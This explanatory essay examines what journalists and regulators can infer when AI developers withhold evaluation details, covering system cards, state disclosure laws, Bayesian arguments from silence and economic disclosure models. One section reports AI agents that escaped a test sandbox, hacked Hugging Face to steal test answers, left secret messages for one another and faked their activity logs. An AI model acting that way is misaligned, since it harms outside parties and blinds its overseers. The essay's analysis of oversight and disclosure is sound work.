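# What outsiders can infer when AI developers withhold evaluation details

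## What AI developers publish and what they hold back

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and decide how much of the testing to publish. Journalists, regulators and researchers see what is published and whatever emerges through lawsuits, leaks and outside evaluators. They have to judge the models even with incomplete information, so they must decide what to make of gaps such as a test that nobody mentions, a score published without an explanation of how the company obtained it, or a refusal to let outsiders look.

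Arguments about withheld evaluation details tend to mix up three questions: what the withholding suggests about the model or its developer, what the published evidence supports by itself, and what penalty, if any, the developer deserves for refusing to disclose. Answering one may not settle the others. For example, a company may deserve a fine for withholding a harmless result, and a model may be dangerous even though its developer broke no rule by saying nothing about it.

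### From a test to a claim of safety

The main public document is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safety judgments. Some companies call theirs a model card or a model report. Cards vary widely in length. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus and a related model was 122 pages long, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17. The institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3.

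Thirty-six of Anthropic's pages dealt with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into computers. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much its model helped people trying to work out how to acquire a bioweapon. OpenAI gave its o3 model 100 "capture the flag" exercises, ranging from high school to professional level, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. Besides testing what a model can do, developers test whether it behaves badly, for example by deceiving its users or underperforming on purpose.

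After such a test, a developer decides whether to release the model by following its safety framework, a written company policy for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this process should work. The developer first decides how much risk it will accept and turns that into a threshold, a measurable level of ability beyond which the model needs protection. It then runs the tests. The scores depend on elicitation, the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to get the model's best performance, and weak elicitation can miss a dangerous ability. Next, the developer compares the scores with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, safeguards of a strength fixed in advance must be in place, and a developer that cannot achieve them should pause. Someone in the company decides on release only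 after these steps. With Claude 4 Opus, Anthropic concluded that the model might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, applied a stricter set of safeguards, and published a separate 25-page report on them.

The conclusion that a model is safe to release therefore depends on the risk threshold, the choice of tests, the elicitation and the strength of the safeguards. A reader who gets only the conclusion has to take all of these on trust. Even the threshold is often poorly defined. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" instead of anything measurable.

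### Six kinds of withholding

A developer withholds information about its testing whenever it could share that information with outsiders and does not, whatever the reason. The term does not imply wrongdoing. It covers at least six situations, which call for different responses.

A developer may have no result to withhold because it never ran the test, but it can still withhold that fact. Clear examples are hard to find because usually only the company knows whether it ran a test. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Maverick covered weapons and cyberattacks but not whether the model could automate AI research, which may mean that Meta never tested for it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law can reward such gaps. If a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and nobody sets a minimum standard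 for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

The developer may also have run the test without mentioning it. In early summer 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills. It disclosed the test on July 21, after the models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier without naming a culprit. If the models had not escaped, OpenAI might or might not have described the test in a later system card.

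A company may also give a result without the method, and Meta's card is an extreme case. Meta reported using expert-designed evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points) to assess risks from chemical, biological and similar weapons. It gave no figures and did not describe the tasks, so a reader learns little beyond the fact that testing took place.

Developers sometimes release a model before its detailed report. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" with a short model card, and promised that a detailed technical report would follow at some point after the model series became generally available.

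Redaction is more visible, since the reader can at least see that something is missing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it withheld the full set of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

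Finally, a developer may refuse outsiders access, though often only in part. After the breach, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, work in its offices for six days. Yet the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. It also reported that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

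An outsider often cannot tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and left it out. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the entries for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 and Zhipu's GLM-4 read "None" for biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research and scheming. These entries record only what the three companies reported. A company can publish the same document if it never tested, if it tested and disliked the answer, or if it got a reassuring answer and did not bother to write it up. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs evidence from inside the company, such as an employee's account, a subpoenaed file or a later admission.

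Even when a developer has promised to publish a risk assessment, outsiders cannot tell from its absence whether the assessment exists. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control (a model escaping its developer's direction), and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the watchdog is right, OpenAI broke a commitment, but it may still have done the assessments.

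### Who must tell whom

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The binding duties come from the states, and as of December 2026 only California's are in force.

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenues exceed $500 million. A large developer must publish its safety framework. It must also publish a transparency report, which may be part of a system card, before or when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

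Other information goes only to officials. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these filings from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymised, aggregated information. A journalist who finds no public record of an incident therefore cannot conclude that the company failed to report it to the state.

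The California law requires a developer to summarise only the assessments it made under its own framework, so the developer can lawfully leave other tests unmentioned. The summary need not include the prompts, tools or effort behind a score. A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. It does not have to give comparable notice about a test it never mentioned.

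New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will give the public the same frameworks and transparency reports that California's law requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Incident reports will go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that developers will have 72 hours to file them, and that lawmakers dropped the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

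Illinois kept the audit requirement in its own law, SB 315. The governor signed it in July 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Here too the public gets a framework and a transparency report, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that a system card can serve as the report. Officials get summaries of internal-use risk assessments, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't need a framework or a yearly independent audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's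 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In the European Union, developers disclose mainly to the regulator. A developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signatories must also generally have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Code provides for publishing summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders in Europe may therefore see less than those in California, even where the regulator sees more.

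Voluntary promises fill some of the remaining gaps. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The frameworks are public, but each company chose the wording that determines what it must disclose and to whom. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and gave them between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%.

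SB 53 made some of these promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is why the Midas Project could present a missing document as a possible breach of law. But vague promises are harder to break, and Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

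The best-known incident of 2026 is unclear in the same way. For its hacking test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined its models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

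Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident. The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, and most of the definition requires serious harm: death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. No such harm had occurred. The remaining clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

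Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had engaged in deception. The agents had got round their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may just have been using every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for evaluations probably did not help OpenAI, which had designed its test to draw out hacking inside a controlled environment and, as far as anyone knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The catastrophic risk requirement was the hardest to meet, since the breach had hurt no one and cost little.

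California's officials took the narrow view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR and Redwood Research published their findings. According to Mission Local, these included agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. The findings are fairly direct evidence on deception, which there had been too few facts to judge in July. They are weaker evidence of a raised risk of catastrophe, so Snow's answer may still be correct. But he gave it before the public had the best evidence on one of the questions it depended on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

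Arnold and Llerena consider the law's drafting circular because a company must report an incident only if it involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe, yet finding that out often takes the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to start. OpenAI itself has since called for a stronger law. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace likewise want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. As the law stood that summer, a mandatory report would have added little to the public record. OpenAI would have had to give the state the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified, a short description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use of a model, and the public would have had no right to see any of this.

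## When silence counts as evidence

Suppose a developer's system card for a new model doesn't mention whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. How much this omission should make readers suspect that the model did badly on the test depends mostly on how that developer usually behaves.

The strength of any piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If silence is three times as probable after a bad result as it is otherwise, the ratio is 3, and silence supports the claim that the result was bad. A ratio of 1 means that the silence has no bearing on the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To get from the ratio to an opinion, a reader also needs a starting point. Bayes' rule connects the two:

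odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

People often estimate how likely a company would be to keep quiet about a bad result, but not how likely it would be to keep quiet about a good one. The closer these two probabilities are, the less outsiders can infer from the company's silence.

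### Two silent firms

Suppose there are two developers, firm A and firm B. Before either publishes its card, an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that each firm ran a certain test and got a bad result, a 50% chance that it ran the test and got a good result, and a 30% chance that it never ran the test. Both firms then publish cards that don't mention the test.

Firm A stays silent after 90% of bad results but only 30% of good ones. Firm B stays silent after 90% of bad results and 85% of good ones. Both are always silent about tests they never ran.

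To update, the outsider multiplies each starting probability by the probability of silence in that case. For firm A, this gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.30, which add up to 0.63, the probability that firm A would stay silent. The outsider then divides each number by 0.63 to get the new probabilities. For firm B, the products are 0.18, 0.425 and 0.30, which add up to 0.905.

| | Before the card | After firm A's silence | After firm B's silence |
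|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, bad result | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| Tested, good result | 50% | 24% | 47% |
| Not tested | 30% | 48% | 33% |

The two firms hide bad results equally often, so the whole difference comes from what they do with good ones. Firm A would probably have published a good result, so its silence makes a good result much less likely. Firm B would probably have said nothing in any case, so an outsider learns almost nothing from its silence. Silence is therefore worse news from a fairly open company than from a secretive one. That doesn't make the secretive company more deserving of trust, since its silence isn't reassuring either.

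Even for firm A, the most likely explanation is that nobody ran the test, since a firm with no result has nothing to publish. If firm A published every good result, its silence would still raise the chance of a bad result to only 37.5%. The chance that it never ran the test would be 62.5%, so a journalist who reported that firm A was hiding a bad result would probably be wrong.

If the outsider learns, perhaps from an employee, that the firm did run the test, the chance of a bad result is 2 in 7, or 29%, before the card appears. Firm A's silence then raises it to 55%, and firm B's to 30%. Finding out whether a test took place can therefore matter more than reasoning about why the card leaves it out.

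The possibility that a test was never run doesn't reassure someone who wants to know how the model would perform. If untested models would do badly as often as tested ones, firm A's silence raises the chance that its model would do badly, tested or not, from 29% to 42%. The chance would be higher still if firms tend to skip tests they expect to go badly.

### What a sound argument from silence needs

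Historians have long argued over this kind of inference, which they call the argument from silence: a source doesn't mention an event, so the event probably didn't happen. The philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the argument into three questions, as Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. If the event had happened, would the author have noticed it? If the author had noticed it, would the author have recorded it? And would the record have survived and come to our attention? Multiplying the probabilities of a "yes" to each question gives a rough estimate of how likely we would be to have the record if the event had happened.

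Because the three probabilities multiply, the argument weakens quickly as they fall. If each is 0.9, the missing record raises an undecided reader's estimate that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, which still means "probably yes" to every question, the estimate stays below 60%.

When a system card doesn't report a good result, outsiders can argue that there probably wasn't one, because the developer would have known about it and had reason to publish it, and they would have seen it. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't show whether there was a bad result or no result at all.

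A developer normally knows the results of its own tests, so the question is usually whether it had a reason to publish them. The law can provide that reason. In California, readers can infer more from a missing summary that SB 53 requires than from a missing test that the law lets a developer leave out. Timing also matters. Readers could infer little from the details missing from the preview card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google DeepMind would have left them out at that stage whatever they showed.

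A developer's reports on its other models can also help outsiders interpret an omission. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* describes a similar problem in geology. Certain rocks seem to form only when one of the Earth's tectonic plates slides beneath another, and geologists disagree about whether the absence of these rocks from a long stretch of the past means that the plates were not moving. The geologist Robert Stern argues that it does, because evidence of plate movement has survived from before and after the gap. In the same way, an omission stands out if a developer reported a test for its last model and its next one, but not for the model in between. But Brewer notes that something peculiar to the middle period might have destroyed the evidence. Similarly, a developer might have changed the format of its cards and then changed it back.

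Silence is also weaker evidence if the outsider hasn't searched thoroughly. Suppose the outsider only skims firm A's card and would miss a published result half the time. The outsider would then find nothing after 65% of good results instead of 30%, and the chance of a bad result would rise to only 23% instead of 29%. This is a practical worry because cards can run to more than a hundred pages and some findings appear in separate reports.

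Silence is even weaker evidence when it is reported second-hand. Milstead examines a Victorian critic, Walter Cassels, who argued that the early Christian bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's writings are mostly lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who doesn't report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. The argument depends on two authors, so there are six probabilities to multiply, and if each is 0.6, the silence should hardly change an undecided reader's view. Someone who sees "None" beside DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's comparison and concludes that DeepSeek never tested its model is also relying on two sources. The institute probably read the documents carefully, so relying on its comparison may weaken the inference only slightly. The inference is weaker when the intermediary is a news story or a short summary.

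Outsiders don't have exact figures for these probabilities. Milstead quotes the philosopher John Lange, who doubted that anyone could determine them for a one-off event. Milstead suggests using a range between the strongest and weakest plausible values. If firm A's chance of staying silent after a good result could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the chance of a bad result after its silence ranges from 34% to 23%. A bad result is never the most likely explanation in that range, and knowing this is more useful than having a precise number based on a guess.

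### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often quote this slogan when they think others are reading too much into missing evidence. Brewer traces it to an 1895 dispute about whether an ice sheet had carried foreign rocks to England. A sceptic said such a glacier should have left a ridge of debris and asked where it was. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence when he denied that the sea had once covered the land. He said it would have left traces in innumerable places, and hardly any had turned up.

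Bell's later argument was sound, and the slogan is false if taken literally. As Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, if finding something would make a claim more probable, then looking for it and not finding it must make the claim less probable, though perhaps only slightly. For example, when Firm A mentions the test, the result is good about 95% of the time, so a mention is reassuring and silence must be somewhat worrying. The chances of a bad result after a mention and after silence, weighted by how often each happens, average out to the original 20%.

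By the same arithmetic, a critic can't count both firm A's mention of the test and its silence about it as evidence of a bad result. An essay on the website Read the Sequences makes the point with a "Fifth Column", a hidden group of enemy agents. Such agents might well delay sabotage for a while, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there are no agents. It is therefore evidence against their existence, though far from proof.

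Still, the slogan is right if "evidence" means proof, since silence almost never proves anything. It is also right when nobody has looked. Stephens points out that if no one has searched for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of evidence for them is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe. This applies to developers as much as to their critics, so a company's report of "no evidence" of a dangerous ability is informative only if its elicitation was strong enough to have found the ability if it existed.

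The slogan also holds when the evidence would be missing either way. Normally, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin suggests that no bear has come by. But Stephens points out that if a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying there, clean snow is no evidence either way. Similarly, Firm B would withhold details almost regardless of what they showed, so its silence is little evidence of what it found.

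In some cases the slogan is false but does little harm. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose analysis Brewer summarises, accepts that missing evidence always counts for something if finding it would have counted. But when nobody had much chance of finding it, the effect is so small that people can ignore it. Palaeontologists had found no coelacanth fossils from after the time of the dinosaurs and believed the fish had died out with them, until someone caught a live one in 1938.

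Brewer thinks that this undervalues weak evidence. Geologists who took the missing rocks seriously asked whether erosion had destroyed them or whether a hotter Earth had recycled its crust faster. These were useful questions even though the absence was weak evidence. Brewer concludes that scientists should treat such absences as evidence, but the example supports a more modest claim, that a weak clue can be worth following up. Firm B's silence gives a journalist enough reason to call the company, but not to publish a story about a bad result.

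### Unanswered questions

A developer's silence can be stronger evidence of a bad result after someone has asked about the result directly. A developer may leave a good result out of a model card because it ran out of space or didn't think anyone would care. Those explanations no longer work after a direct question, because the developer knows someone is interested and could give a reassuring answer in a sentence. Silence after a good result becomes less probable, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a bad result goes up.

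Suppose a reporter asks firm B about the missing test. The firm would ignore the question 90% of the time if the result was bad, 40% if it was good, and 80% if it never ran the test. The test's absence from firm B's card had barely changed the outsider's estimates. If the firm also ignores the reporter, those estimates become 28% for a bad result, 30% for a good one and 42% for no test, which is close to the estimates after firm A's silence.

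Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain this kind of silence as a conflict of motives. People want their audience to believe certain things, but they may be reluctant to lie or afraid of the penalty. They give the convenient answer if it is true or if they are willing to lie, and they go quiet if it is false and they are unwilling to lie. Silence is therefore most revealing when the source knows the answer, has a stake in it, and would suffer for lying. A chief executive who ignores a question at a legislative hearing, where false testimony is a crime, reveals more than a junior spokesperson who ignores one in the street.

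To test whether people reason this way, the researchers asked 325 British adults about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. Participants took the silence as a bad sign for the reform when the question invited good news. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when lying in parliament was illegal. The model's predictions closely matched participants' average answers.

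The model fitted an earlier experiment by the same team less well. In that experiment, a worker wouldn't say whether a colleague had misbehaved. When the two were friends, participants reasoned as the model predicted. When they were enemies, the worker's knowledge and an official setting weakened the inference from silence instead of strengthening it. Young and colleagues suspect that participants allowed for loyalty, since people may avoid getting even a disliked colleague into trouble, but no version of the model they tried reproduced the results. Employees of AI companies may likewise keep quiet out of loyalty, or because they signed confidentiality agreements. Both experiments measured what people infer from silence, not how often they are right.

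When a source has a real reason not to answer, such as a court case, its silence is much weaker evidence about the facts. The same applies to a company with a policy of refusing all questions about unreleased tests, but only if it follows that policy consistently. If it answers when the news is good and cites the policy when the news is bad, the policy doesn't explain its silence. Klieber (2024) writes in *Conversational silence reconsidered* that silence in conversation can communicate acceptance, rejection or a neutral attitude. A company's failure to deny a claim is therefore a weak basis for saying that it admitted the claim.

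An omission can be revealing even when nobody has asked for the information, if everyone knows which question matters. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 students a fictional application to study mathematics at university. When the applicant's mathematics teacher praised only his punctuality and smart appearance, the students' opinion of him fell. The same praise from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect, since the tutor might not have known how good he was at mathematics. When the teacher had already praised his mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised his rating slightly. A system card that describes many minor tests in detail but leaves out biological weapons is a little like the teacher's reference.

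A test's absence from a model card is stronger evidence that the test wasn't run when readers can expect the card to be complete. Harris and colleagues compare this to a railway timetable. If Oxford isn't listed, the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. If a developer promised to list every dangerous capability evaluation it ran, a missing entry would likewise be strong evidence that the developer hadn't run that evaluation or had broken its promise. Without such a promise, readers have to guess how much the developer chose to leave out.

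### Several silences with one cause

A reporter may find that a developer left a test out of its system card and its launch announcement, then ignored two emails about it. These four silences are not much more damning than one, because they are not separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the reporter knows that firm A ran the test, so the odds of a bad result start at 2 to 5. One silence has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds to 6 to 5, or 55%. If all four silences were independent and equally strong, their combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the probability of a bad result would be 97%. But perhaps firm A's lawyers decided before the launch that nobody would discuss the test. The other three silences would then have followed whatever the result was, so each has a ratio of 1 once the reporter has counted the first, and the probability stays at 55%.

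*The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), a Secular Frontier blog post about the silence of ancient authors, gives the general rule that a second silence adds evidence only if, given the first, it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. A third must pass the same test given the first two. In practice, the reporter needs to know who made each decision. A further refusal can add evidence if a regulator's question forces the company to reconsider its policy, but silence after a third email to the same press office probably can't.

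Different organisations can also be silent for the same reason. Several developers might leave out the same test because they follow the same industry custom or received similar legal advice. Outside investigators who are free to speak may still report nothing on a subject because they couldn't examine it. For example, METR and Redwood Research reported no finding about OpenAI's safeguards because they had agreed not to examine them, so their silence is not independent support for a suspicion based on what OpenAI itself left out.

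## Why firms with good results should speak, and why many do not

In the example above, firm A published most of its good results and firm B hardly any. Economists have asked which a self-interested firm would choose to do. Their best-known answer is that a firm should publish any result except the very worst, so outsiders can infer that a silent firm has the worst result. This answer depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI developers much better than others.

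### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, for example by saying "at least six", but cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have charged more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to state the exact number.

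Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The average among the silent students is then 2.9, and anyone who knows this will treat a silent student as a 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by revealing their averages. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, so students between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. This continues until only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain from revealing it.

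Grossman asked whether governments need laws that force sellers to disclose, in addition to laws against lying. In his model they don't, even when the seller is a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as possible.

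If the argument held literally, every gap in a system card would be proof of the worst possible result. Readers would also have to assume the worst result consistent with any vague statement. If a developer reported only that its model fell below a danger threshold, they should assume that it fell just below, as a buyer should take a seller's "at least six" to mean six.

The argument needs all of these premises:

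- The firm has the result, and outsiders know that it does.
- Publishing the result costs the firm nothing.
- Outsiders can check what the firm publishes.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good.
- Outsiders are sceptical enough to think badly of a silent firm.

Milgrom pointed out that the premise about outsiders' knowledge is demanding. The buyer in his model must be able to verify both the facts that the salesman reports and a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

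He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The results left out of a short system card could therefore be merely less good than the ones included.

### Doubt about whether a result exists

Companies often withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor. Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that this happens because outsiders can't be sure a company has any information, so a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

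A simple version of the model shows how much bad news developers can hide this way. Suppose an AI model's safety lies between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The developer has a test result with probability p. A developer without a result cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders judge a developer by its published result or, if it is silent, by the average safety of all silent developers' AI models. Each developer wants outsiders to rate its AI model as highly as possible, so it publishes any result above some cut-off t and hides any result below it.

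The silent developers are a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their models' average safety is 1/2. A share pt have a result below the cut-off, and their average is t/2. The average for all silent developers is therefore:

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives:

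pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The same algebra gives the share of developers that stay silent, √(1 − p), and the share of silent developers that are hiding a result, 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer has a result | Cut-off for publishing | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
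| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only half of developers have a result, most of the silent ones have none, which lets many others hide bad results. As outsiders become surer that results exist, fewer developers can hide theirs, and silence becomes stronger evidence of a bad result. But even a 1% chance that a developer has no result lets the worst 9% of results stay hidden.

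Smith shows that the cut-off below which firms hide their results in this kind of model is always below the average, so no firm hides an above-average result. Uncertainty about whether a test took place can explain why a developer hides bad results, but not why firm B also hides most of its good ones.

Outsiders can sometimes learn that a result exists without learning what it is. Charnock and colleagues describe a possible contract for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. In the model, this would move p close to 1, and outsiders could no longer mistake a developer that blocked the findings for one that had none.

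Jung and Kwon identified another clue. Suppose a developer hides a result of 0.35 because outsiders rate silent developers at 0.41. If a leak then lowers their rating of its model to 0.2, the developer gains by publishing the 0.35 to show that the model is better than they now think. If the test took place before the leak, publishing the result also reveals that the developer had been withholding it.

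But late publication is not always a bad sign. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) models a firm that may learn up to two results over two periods. If the firm publishes only one, investors should think better of it if it publishes late rather than early. A firm that had a second, tolerable result from the start might have published it early, so early silence makes a second result less likely. The model assumes that the firm never promised a date, so a developer that misses its own deadline can't rely on this defence.

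### The cost of publishing

A firm may also keep quiet because publishing is expensive. Smith presents a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, in which everyone knows that the firm has a result but publishing it costs an amount c. A firm speaks only if its result, minus the cost, is better than the average of the results that stay hidden. At the cut-off the two are equal:

t − c = average of all results below t

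If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average below t is t/2, so t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 stops the worst 20% of firms from publishing. A cost of 0.3 stops 60%, including some with above-average results, and at 0.5 no firm publishes. Costs can therefore explain why a firm like B doesn't publish.

The effect of a disclosure cost depends on how bad the hidden results could be. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) includes an example in which results far below the average are rare but there is no worst possible result. Every firm then discloses unless the cost exceeds about 0.7 standard deviations, because any silent group would include results so bad that its best members would rather disclose despite the cost. On the scale from 0 to 1, a cost of 0.7 standard deviations would silence about 40% of firms. Moderate costs are thus a less convincing explanation for silence about dangers with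 extreme worst cases, such as help with biological weapons.

For AI developers, the drawbacks of disclosing a test come mostly from publishing its details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns attempts to get around a model's safeguards, warns that publishing exact prompts can make misuse easier. Publishing them can also spoil the test, because later models may have trained on them. The paper recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. These drawbacks are a good reason to withhold prompts, but a poor reason to withhold a summary of the result or the fact that the test took place.

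Competition can give firms another reason to stay silent. Smith notes that companies often redact contracts in their filings with the US financial regulator, and that executives refuse questions about amounts, places and dates. Whether competition discourages a firm from sharing good news depends on what rivals would learn from it. Announcing an innovation that rivals can't copy impresses investors and discourages competitors. A firm has more reason to hide evidence of strong demand, which would attract competitors. Similarly, an AI developer that explained how it made its model hard to misuse would show rivals how to do the same, but they would learn very little from a low score on a weapons test.

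### Investors, regulators and restaurants

A result showing that a model is good at hacking may please the developer's investors, who see a capable product, and alarm its regulators. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, show that a firm facing such a divided audience may keep quiet if it dislikes risk and is unsure whose preferences will matter. This holds even if publishing is free and everyone knows that the firm has a result.

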